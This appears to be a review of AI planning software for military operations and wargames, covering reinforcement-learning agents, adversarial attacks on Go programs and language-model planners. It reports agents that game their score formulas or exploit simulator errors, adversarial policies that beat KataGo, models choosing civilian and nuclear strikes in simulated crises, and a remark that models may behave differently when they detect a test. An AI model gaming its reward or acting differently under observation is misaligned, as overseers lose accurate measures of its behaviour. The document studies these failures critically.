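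| Score | Points gained or lost at each step | +1 for an enemy unit destroyed, −1 for a friendly one, half as much for damage, and −0.01 for each kilometre from the goal |

The agent's policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action based on the current state. At first its choices are close to random. After each batch of simulated fighting, the training program adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they earned more points than expected and less likely if they earned fewer. When the score stops rising or the allotted computing time runs out, the developer freezes the policy and tests it. Training reflects the commander's purpose only through the score, and the terrain and the enemy only through the simulation.

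### The TigerClaw experiments

Goecks and colleagues modelled a brigade attack called TigerClaw in *StarCraft II* and OpSim. Training in *StarCraft II* took more than five days, even though their computers ran 12,800 battles a day. Over 100 test battles, the agent scored slightly higher and lost fewer units than a human player did over ten.

In OpSim, the agent trained on 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. The researchers compared it with a commander program that followed rules military experts had written from doctrine. Across 100 test battles, the agent cut average friendly losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4. It did so by attacking only with companies of tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and keeping its vulnerable units out of the fight.

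The agent found these tactics without being taught doctrine, and an officer might well approve of them. But the researchers tested each agent on the scenario it had practised. An agent that has played tens of thousands of battles should do well against a person who has played ten. The result does not show which would do better in an unfamiliar battle.

The agent that sent armoured units across impassable ground came from early work on the same project. Researchers can easily miss such a fault during training because they mostly watch the score, which rises whether the agent is learning tactics or exploiting an error in the simulator. Goecks and colleagues called for better tools to show what a trained agent does. They also suggested using reinforcement learning deliberately to find simulator errors, which is a good use for it, although errors that nobody notices will remain.

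The trained agents would also sacrifice units for a higher final score. In *StarCraft II*, the points for crossing the riverbed made up for the loss of one unit. In OpSim, leaving a unit 20 km from its goal for five steps lowered the score by 1 point, as much as losing a friendly unit. A developer can raise the penalty for losses, but if it is too high, the agent may score highest by not attacking. Goecks and colleagues found this balance hard to achieve in practice.

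*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a recent Army prototype, an agent trained to lead a squad of about ten soldiers against a similar enemy squad in a simulated village. The mission was to destroy the enemy. After nearly four hours of training, the score had levelled off, but the squad never killed anyone. Corbett then tried four variations of the training method. The highest-scoring variation, at 8.66 points per run, also had no kills.

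Corbett thinks the training settled too early on a mediocre policy. The scoring may be part of the reason. The squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, so it could collect up to 10 points over the 5,000 decisions of a run without firing a shot. Destroying ten enemies earned 9.5 points and ended the run, while losing the whole squad carried a 10-point penalty. Approaching slowly and then winning would have scored highest, but an agent that was still bad at fighting could score better by avoiding a fight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the points for approaching were only meant to guide the squad towards its mission.

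Soldiers in the simulator also could not take cover in buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead. These are serious gaps in a fight for a village, and a better score formula would not fix them. To add some of the knowledge the simulation lacks, Corbett now proposes to start the training from the leader's own plan, but has not yet tested the idea.

### Why results worsen as battles grow

TigerClaw took days of training for one scenario. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (Black and Darken, Naval Postgraduate School, 2024) measured how an agent's performance changes when the battle gets bigger and the amount of training stays the same. The experiments used Atlatl, a simple combat game on a board of hexagons, in which players score for damaging enemy units and holding a city. Larger boards also had more units. On each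 size of board, an agent trained for 10 million steps against a scripted opponent and then played 100,000 randomly generated games against the same opponent.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent. One received the full board, and the other received an exact picture of the area around the unit it was moving and a compressed summary of everything further away. The table gives the average scores for both, for the script playing against itself, and for a player making random moves.

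| Board | Agent with local picture | Agent with full board | Script | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

The agent with a local view scored higher than the script on boards up to 5 × 5 but lower on boards of 6 × 6 and above. On the largest board, the agent that saw the full board did little better than random moves. The script's score hardly changed, because its rules apply to a board of any size.

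Black and Darken attribute the decline to the number of possible situations, which grows exponentially. Six different units can occupy a 3 × 3 board in 60,480 ways, and 10 million training steps can cover them many times over. Twenty-four units can occupy a 12 × 12 board in about 10⁵¹ ways, so nearly every position the agent meets is new. Larger boards also delay the results of a decision. These experiments used a discount factor of 0.93, so points that arrive 50 decisions later count for less than 3% of their value. Black and Darken expect that more training would let the agent handle somewhat larger boards.

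The local picture helped by making the problem smaller, but it discarded information. It added together distant units that lay in the same direction, so two weak units could look like one strong one. Simplifications like this are hard to avoid in a large battle, and each can hide a fact the plan depends on.

Another approach is to divide the work, as armies do. In a dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) arranged learning agents in a chain of command, but initial tests showed no improvement. Black and Darken (2025) got better results in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* by combining learning with scripts. A learning agent chose where each group of three units should go, while scripts controlled the units' movement and combat. On 10 × 10 boards, this combination averaged 490 points, compared with −1 for the script alone and −603 for agents that controlled each unit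 directly.

Black and Darken repeated the experiment with five sets of scenarios, and the mixture's score varied widely around its average, from 13 to 692. They tested each agent on the same ten scenarios and against the same scripted opponent it had trained with. The improvement therefore shows that the agent can learn a larger problem when scripts handle the details, but not how it would do against an enemy that behaves differently.

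### A test on unseen wildfires

The most thorough recent test of agents in unfamiliar conditions concerns firefighting, not combat. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained agents to coordinate ten aircraft against a simulated wildfire. The experiment leaves out the hardest part of military planning, an enemy who studies the plan for weaknesses. But the coordinator must still divide a small force among several threatened places while the situation changes.

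The simulation, from the German Aerospace Center, covers an area of 10 km by 10 km. Five of the aircraft are seaplanes, and five are smaller electric aircraft that take off vertically. Every ten simulated minutes, the coordinator receives data on the fire, the weather and the aircraft. It then assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas, and the aircraft picks its own targets based on that tactic. The score starts at 1 and falls with the burnt area, its cost, the emissions and the casualties. It falls by another 1 if the fire escapes from the simulated area.

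Çetinkaya and colleagues trained three coordinators, each on 150,000 fires. One trained on Palisades, a scenario modelled on the Californian fire of January 2025, and another on an imaginary fire near a town in the Pyrenees. The third trained on both at once. Palisades was much easier than the Pyrenees scenario. Aircraft with randomly chosen tactics contained 88% of the fires in Palisades and 5.5% in the Pyrenees.

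The researchers then ran 1,000 test fires in each scenario, using the same starting points and weather for every method. They added a third scenario, the Greek island of Salamis, which no coordinator had trained on. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed rule that sent seaplanes to protect urban areas and electric aircraft to protect water sources.

| Method | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis (unseen) |
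|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades performed excellently there but worse than random tactics on Salamis. Testing it only on Palisades fires would not have revealed this failure. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy, since almost any tactic contained the fire and training therefore did little to teach the agent which tactics were better. The coordinator trained in the Pyrenees still outperformed the fixed rule and random tactics in both easier scenarios.

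Training on both scenarios gave the highest average everywhere, although its lead over each specialist in that specialist's own scenario was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit on Salamis seems to come from including the hard scenario, because the coordinator trained only on the Pyrenees did nearly as well. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained only one coordinator of each kind, so their statistical tests account for random variation in the fires but not in the training. Repeating the training several times would show whether the gap between 0.785 and 0.824 is reliable. The drop to 0.381 leaves little doubt that the Palisades coordinator had a serious weakness.

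An agent can overfit within a single scenario too. The researchers trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always began at the same point. It scored 0.927 on those fires and −0.069 when the starting point varied within 4 square kilometres. The first score is far higher than the 0.017 of the coordinator trained on varied fires only because it measures performance on one fire that the agent had trained on many thousands of times.

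Bad weather lowered every score. With temperatures 5 °C higher, drier air and 20% more wind, the score of the coordinator trained on both scenarios fell from 0.973 to 0.380 in Palisades, while the fixed rule's fell to 0.148. A commander would still have been right to choose the coordinator over the fixed rule, but one who used the coordinator's usual score to decide how many aircraft to send would have sent too few.

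A coordinator that spent the first half of its training on Palisades and the second half on the Pyrenees did worse in both than one that trained on them together, perhaps because it partly forgot the first. All of the coordinators had two advantages that real commanders lack: perfect information about the fire and aircraft that always followed orders.

### An opponent that searches for weaknesses

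By moving the test to an island, the researchers gave the Palisades coordinator a fire it handled badly. An intelligent enemy can look for such cases on purpose. Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, is useful for studying this because a computer can simulate its rules perfectly, so a trained agent's loss can't be due to a missing constraint or wrong value in the simulation.

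Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself and was far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo would respond to any position but could not see its internal workings. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

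The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked this method and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured all of it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

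The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better in general. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo in the same way. The attack also works against several other leading programs. *Vision transformer*, a web page on the research, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

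- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The improved program resisted the original adversary, but a new one beat a December 2023 version in 91% of games with a different trick. Another beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games.
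- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The ring attack beat that program too.

The second defence partly worked. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much before each move. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against a defender that searched much more deeply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

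An enemy who wanted to attack planning software this way would need a copy of it, or of something similar enough to share its weaknesses, and a simulation to practise in. Physical limits would also rule out many strange moves that are possible on a Go board. But military agents have had far less training than KataGo, in much less accurate simulations. People may be a useful defence, since even amateurs can see a ring attack coming once somebody has explained it. An officer who knew the software's weaknesses could watch for attempts to exploit them.

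### What varied training can and cannot cover

The usual remedy for these failures is to train on more varied conditions, and the wildfire results support it. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. If ten conditions, such as weather or enemy strength, can each take three values, there are 59,049 combinations. At that size, 150,000 training runs can cover each one two or three times. With 20 conditions, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. An agent does not need to practise every one, since many require the same response, but the developer seldom knows in advance which ones require different responses.

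A deeper limit is that training covers only variations that someone thought to include. The wildfire simulations varied the starting point and the wind, but no aircraft broke down and no airport closed. More fires of the same kind would not prepare the coordinator for a closed airport. If a combat simulator has no weight limits for bridges, an agent can train in every season against every type of enemy and still send tanks over a bridge that cannot hold them. Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go did produce variations that no person had designed, but the next attacker still found one that the training had not covered.

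Testing an agent in a simulator built by another team can expose some of these shared omissions, because that team may have left out different things. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) describes one of a few such tests. Its agents trained in one simulator, PyReason, and then played the same scenario 500 times in PyReason, in the military simulator AFSIM and in *StarCraft II*. In the basic single-agent version, the state consisted of four numbers, the positions of the agent and its opponent. The simulators could differ in few ways with a state that small, so even a perfect match between their results would be weak evidence about a brigade attack.

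In a larger comparison from computer security, *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), agents trained to attack computer networks were moved among four platforms without retraining. They lost no performance between closely matched platforms. In a harder case, their win rate fell from 60.5% on the platform where they had trained to 45.2% on the new one. This pattern fits the simulation lemma, by which small differences between two models can reduce a policy's performance only by a limited amount.

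An air combat agent's success in a new aircraft can depend heavily on the settings of the controller that flies it. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports an agent that trained only on a simulated F-16 fighter and then flew four other aircraft in one-on-one fights against a fixed opponent. The agent chose the tactics, and a separate controller turned its choices into movements of the aircraft. The agent won 45.5% of fights in the four new aircraft when the researchers set the controller for each one, and 13.2% when they left the F-16 settings in place. In the F-22, it won 80% of fights with the aircraft's own settings and none with the F-16 settings.

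The same tactics therefore succeeded or failed depending on whether the layer below could carry them out. The solution worked because someone already had the right settings for every aircraft. A planner that sends orders to human units faces a similar problem, but it has no equivalent settings that describe how a tired company will carry out an order at night.

None of these experiments put an agent in charge of real units. Corbett plans an in-person trial to measure whether the Army prototype saves leaders time and mental effort. The prototype could save both and still recommend plans that fail, so the trial would also need to have soldiers carry out the plans against an opponent who is free to respond.

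## Language models as planners and as simulated opponents

Unlike a trained agent, a language model does not need to practice in a simulation, so staff can describe a new weapon in the prompt instead of retraining the software. But the model can write a fluent plan that no calculation has checked.

### How a language model drafts a course of action

The software combines the commander's order, the tables of units and supplies, and the latest reports into one long text. It adds the map as an image or as a list of places and coordinates. The language model processes all this as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the plan is complete.

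Suppose a convoy leaves at 04:00 and must travel 90 km at 30 km/h. An optimiser divides the distance by the speed and schedules the convoy's arrival for 07:00. A language model might write 06:00, because that time often appears in similar orders. These errors are becoming rarer, since many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer and some can run a route-planning program. But unless the developer adds a check, a model can still give an arrival time that doesn't match the distance and speed. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists other errors of this kind, such as conflicting actions, using more ammunition than is available, and physically impossible manoeuvres.

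An optimiser's plan obeys every limit in its model of the operation but can break any limit the model leaves out. A language model's training text may supply some of the missing limits, for example that a small country bridge cannot bear a tank. The commander can also state the purpose in words, so nobody has to convert it into a numerical score. This removes one cause of misdirected plans, although the language model can still misinterpret the purpose.

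In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a design in which a language model interprets the operational plan alongside images, video, speech and text from the battlefield. As with CADET, much of the plan depends on predicting what the enemy will do, and Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction can put troops at greater risk.

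The US Defense Department is already paying for such systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a prototype by Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Thunderforge is meant to draft operation plans with language models and test courses of action in automated wargames.

### Reading the situation

A planner has to understand the situation before it can write a useful plan. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this understanding with 424 multiple-choice questions drawn from battles on the MiaoSuan wargaming platform. It compared human volunteers, from beginners to military instructors, with four models that can read images.

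| Task | People | Doubao-v1 | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4V | Qwen-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where units are relative to each other | 80.1 | 71.3 | 43.7 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Where units are relative to key points | 80.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| Which side has the stronger force | 78.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Analysis of the whole situation | 85.9 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Overall score, including two other tasks | 79.9 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 27.0 | 26.4 |

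The best model was about 9 points behind people at judging where units stood relative to each other. It was much further behind at analysing the whole situation, which requires reasoning through several facts in sequence. A planner with this weakness could write a plan for the wrong problem because it misread the situation, even if it placed every unit correctly.

The models' scores for whole-situation analysis match 7, 3, 9 and 2 correct answers out of 24. If there were only 24 such questions, the ranking among the models means little, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

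### Planning with missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in January and February 2026. Each model wrote a course of action for each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each plan could earn up to 3 points for choosing targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. The researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

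With complete information, Claude averaged 0.84, GPT-5.4 Pro 0.79 and Gemini 0.77. All the models did worse in cities and mountains than in open terrain, and worse when one side was much stronger. Claude's score fell from 0.94 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities. The researchers then removed some of the sentences in each scenario or replaced facts with conflicting reports.

| Information in the scenario | Claude Opus 4.6's score |
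|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

When much of the information was missing, the models often relied on whatever simple figures remained. For example, if they had troop numbers but no terrain details, they tended to base the plan on a comparison of the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other without mentioning the conflict. A staff officer could not tell from such a plan that a patrol was needed to check which report was right.

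Some decline is unavoidable, since anyone would plan worse without 60% of the facts. Li and colleagues did not test human officers under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the models. The scoring also has no category for asking for more information, so a plan that began with reconnaissance could lose points for not naming its targets.

Three language models graded the text of the plans using checklists from experts in military law, and nobody ran the plans in a simulator. All three judges were among the nine models being tested. Language-model judges using these checklists agreed with human experts on 88.9% of legal verdicts in a sample of 27 scenarios. This agreement is useful evidence about the legal scores, but it doesn't show whether the judges would notice an impossible march. A plan with the 06:00 arrival time from the earlier example might still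 earn full marks for timing.

The benchmark also covered three small models that can run on a laptop. A headquarters might need such models if it lost its network connection. They scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and took about half a minute per decision. Compressing Phi-3 Mini, one of the three, to save memory reduced its score from 0.22 to 0.12. A staff that normally uses a large model over a network could therefore get much worse plans if the enemy cut the connection.

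### Choosing targets from a menu

Drinkall tested the older models GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated crisis among six imaginary nations. In each simulation, one model played all six nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 physical (kinetic) attacks. Five of these attacks were on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on dual-use targets such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

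| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

In each simulation, six nations take three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 actions. Choosing these at random from the list would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets, so all three models mostly avoided such strikes. Mostly avoiding them still falls short of the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. The models also chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on. The average expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

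Half the actions on the list were physical attacks, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Repeating the simulations with a different list would show how much the choice of actions affected the results. The study also had no human comparison, so its results can rank the three models but cannot show whether officers would have done better. WARBENCH tested newer models, which wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a fixed list. Claude's recommendations complied with the law in 92.0% of the opportunities for a violation, GPT-5.4 Pro's in 88.5% and Gemini's in 85.0%. These figures cannot be compared directly with Drinkall's, but they show that models were still recommending some unlawful actions in early 2026.

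### Checking a written plan in a simulator

One remedy for a plan that reads well but cannot be carried out is to run it in a simulation. Huang and colleagues' system, IFPV, first divides the drafting among several software agents. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third assigns actions and launch times to the aircraft. A rule-based program then checks the plan for violated constraints and returns it for repair if it finds any.

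The finished plan runs in ACTS, a two-dimensional simulator in which bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre. The attackers follow the plan exactly, while a small language model, Qwen3-8B, controls the defenders' response. The researchers trained the model on recorded ACTS battles to predict where the attacking aircraft would go.

IFPV's plans succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In a separate test against a simpler defence, dividing the work raised the success rate from 72% to 86% and cut average aircraft losses from 2.28 to 1.33. These are useful gains within the simulator. Success rates also varied widely among general-purpose models, which is a reason a staff should not judge a plan by how well it reads.

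Huang and colleagues compared how a language model, human experts and the ACTS simulator ranked seven IFPV plans. The language model only read the plans. The same plan came first in its ranking and the simulator's, but it ranked fourth a plan that suffered severe losses in ACTS and came sixth there. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it may only mean that ACTS is built on the same ideas about air defence that the experts hold.

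A simulator can reliably catch a plan that uses more missiles than an aircraft carries or sends two aircraft to attack in the wrong order. It can't catch an error that it contains itself. In ACTS, a weapon's chance of hitting falls with distance according to the formula

p = p₀(α + β(1 − d/R)), with α + β = 1

Here p₀ is the basic chance of a hit, d is the distance to the target and R is the weapon's maximum range. Suppose p₀ is 0.4 and α is 0.5. At maximum range, the chance of a hit is 0.2, so an aircraft that faces three missiles there survives 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. If the real missile is as accurate at maximum range as it is close up, the aircraft survives 0.6³, or 22%, of the time. The simulator would then make routes along the edge of the missile's range look safer than they are, and running it more times or using a cleverer defender would not reveal the mistake.

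The models that draft IFPV's plans did not learn from ACTS, so they do not automatically share its errors. But IFPV ranks candidate plans by their results in ACTS, which favours plans that benefit from those errors. Drafting plans with a language model and ranking them in a simulator is therefore also subject to the optimizer's curse, especially if the staff generates hundreds of drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

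The check becomes less useful as the planner and simulator share more errors. Suppose 20% of drafts have a fatal flaw, and the simulator passes every sound plan and catches 90% of the flawed ones. It then approves the 80% of drafts that are sound and another 2% that are flawed, so 1 in 41 approved plans is flawed. Now suppose half of the flaws come from assumptions that the simulator shares. It catches none of these and still catches 90% of the rest. Flawed plans that pass now make up 11% of all drafts, so about 1 in 8 approved plans is flawed, although an approval would look the same to the staff as before.

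### The same software on both sides

A simulated enemy can share the planner's assumptions too. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a November 2026 talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division. Niewood said the tools his staff use to explore courses of action for Blue work equally well for Red, and that they plan to use them for both. A year earlier, the Air Force had asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame.

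Using one language model to play both sides saves work and lets a staff run many more games, but the model may miss the same weaknesses as Red that it missed as Blue. For example, it might write a Blue plan that relies on one port and doesn't account for sabotage of the cranes. If it doesn't try sabotage as Red either, the plan will look safe. Go programs that trained against copies of themselves had a similar blind spot. Using a different company's model for Red may help, but large models are trained on much of the same text, so their blind spots may overlap.

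IFPV's tests show how much the choice of opponent can affect a plan's measured success. Gemini's plans succeeded in 59% of runs in the easy scenario and 55% in the difficult one against a simple defence with no prediction model. They succeeded in 100% and 73% against GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, and in 48% and 51% against the defender trained on ACTS. GLM-5 was the weakest of the three opponents, and a staff that tested only against it would have been far too confident in its plans. Some of the GLM-5 results appear to come from very few runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

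Niewood recognised that real adversaries may think differently from Americans, and said the Air Force was working with intelligence agencies to understand them. He also said his staff do not really know how to incorporate the fog of war (the uncertainty in which commanders have to act), even for Blue. He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. A persona is a set of instructions for a language model to act as a particular kind of person.

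*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, in which people play open-ended wargames alongside or against personas run by language models. This can give a planner more ideas about what an enemy might do. But Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between language models provide data on language models, not on human behaviour. A persona of a Chinese general is especially hard to check because China has not recently fought a major regional war that outsiders could observe.

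An AI opponent's behaviour can also depend on how the designer sets up the game. Panda and Reddie describe experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played opposing sides in nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which two nuclear-armed AI players avoided war over a disputed border, and did so again after the organisers gave one of them, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

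The organisers suspect that the goals written into a game cause escalation, while Panda and Reddie point to training text full of coercive strategy. Each version of the game was run only a few times, too few to distinguish between these explanations. Players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this difference raises the same doubt here as it does about Drinkall's results. A practical lesson for planners is to test a plan against several versions of Red with different goals, because a plan that works only against a cautious Red depends on how Red's instructions were written.

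### AI and simulation in large wargames

In the largest recent wargames, people still make the main decisions, and software mostly helps to determine and analyse the results. The US Air Force first used the WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. According to *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* (Jamison, 2026), more than 150 participants played six moves, each representing 24 hours. Simulations helped to determine the results, and AI sped up the analysis.

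WarMatrix also records decisions and the evidence behind them, which could help developers who later use the data distinguish players' choices from outcomes produced by the rules. The published account gives no measure of how accurate the simulated outcomes were, so the game shows that the system can support a large event but not that its results are realistic.

Global 21 was the largest wargame in the Naval War College's history, with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe two separate uses of software in the game. Simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped adjudicators determine whether each side could find and track certain ships, while language models and an AI system called MAGE helped analysts study the game's records.

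The simulations needed far more detail than the players would normally supply. An admiral might order a group of ships to block a strait, but a simulation needs each ship's position, course and speed, and the number of missiles in each salvo. The organisers therefore assigned some players to a "Battle Watch", which made these small decisions while the simulation ran. Analysts had to separate the Battle Watch's choices from the commanders' choices. Otherwise, they might have blamed an admiral's plan for a loss that resulted from a decision the Battle Watch made during adjudication.

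Compton and colleagues warn that designers can end up shaping a game around its simulation tools. If a model takes an hour to run, they may be tempted to set the length of a turn to suit it. If the model accepts only certain kinds of data, players may have to express their decisions in that form, and an unusual order could be lost before anyone tests it. For example, Van Riper's use of couriers in Millennium Challenge would have no effect in a simulation whose data can't represent how orders are sent. Two of the organisers had urged caution the year before in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025).

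The AI tools could process large amounts of data but were poor at identifying which player decisions mattered and at combining evidence from different sources. The organisers kept MAGE's findings separate from those of human analysts to compare the two, which is a sensible precaution while the tools are unproven.

A few Army War College seminars used language models in the 2026 academic year to help decide game outcomes faster, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. This makes sense for a class that would otherwise spend its time on rules. It would be riskier in a game meant to test a plan, because a model can describe a plausible battle without calculating losses, and players may take the description as evidence about the plan.

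### Off-the-shelf models and artificial settings

One objection to the alarming experiments is that they test off-the-shelf models in unrealistic settings. A military system might use a model tuned on doctrine, connect it to route-planning software and have officers check every draft. Drinkall accepts that the simulated crisis does not predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The border-dispute game supports the objection about settings, because one change to Red's instructions turned a peaceful result into a nuclear one.

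WARBENCH provides further evidence that public versions of models can differ from military ones. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, and all three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region. A supplier would probably change such behaviour before selling a planning tool to an army, and that change could also affect the plans.

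But off-the-shelf and military models are less distinct than the objection implies. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, and that the Pentagon requires its organisations to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time to tune a new model or test it thoroughly. Drinkall also considers it plausible that some harmful tendencies would survive tuning, because developers find it hard to make a model unlearn them.

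The objection is a good reason not to treat the published failure rates as forecasts, but it does not show that military versions are safe. Showing that would require comparing the complete system, including its tuned model, calculation tools and human reviewers, with officers doing the same tasks without it. The Air Force's DASH trials come closer to this than the benchmarks do. Even a realistic test may not predict how models behave in use, because they may act differently when they detect signs of a test.

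## Trials of planning software against human staffs

The US Air Force has compared planning software with military personnel on similar problems in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Most experiments with language models do not include a human comparison. In the published results, the software was faster and, in one trial, also scored higher on quality. But no real forces carried out the plans, so the quality scores depend on someone's judgement of what would have worked.

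### How a DASH trial works

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes two-week trials held in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation, first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools. Teams of programmers watch, then write software to help with one decision, such as which weapon to use against a target. The programmers test it in further simulations while the battle managers suggest improvements. At the end, the Air Force compares the results with the software to those of the first run.

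Because the run without software always comes first, some of the improvement may be due to practice. The Air Force can't reverse the order, since the tools don't exist at the start, but it could have a second crew practise the same kind of problem for two weeks without any tools. The programmers also develop their software on scenarios much like the final ones, so the trials give little evidence of how a tool would handle a different kind of problem.

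Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, of the squadron that hosts the trials, calls them experiments and distinguishes them from tests, which people expect to pass. The Air Force uses the trials to work out what software it should buy. They are better suited to that than to measuring how well a finished tool plans.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The first trial, in April 2025, involved deciding which actions, from attack to resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object on the battlefield. Four companies and one military team wrote software for American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the battle managers did on their own and produced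 three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the trial, said the software's errors were on par with human ones.

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, six companies and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for each target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many per minute. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Col. John Ohlund, who directed the trial, as saying that the software made recommendations 16 times faster. The two officers may have been describing different tools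 or measuring different things.

Neither figure includes the time an officer needs to check the results. If checking takes two minutes for each course of action, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. The tools ranked their recommendations, so an officer short of time could check only the first few.

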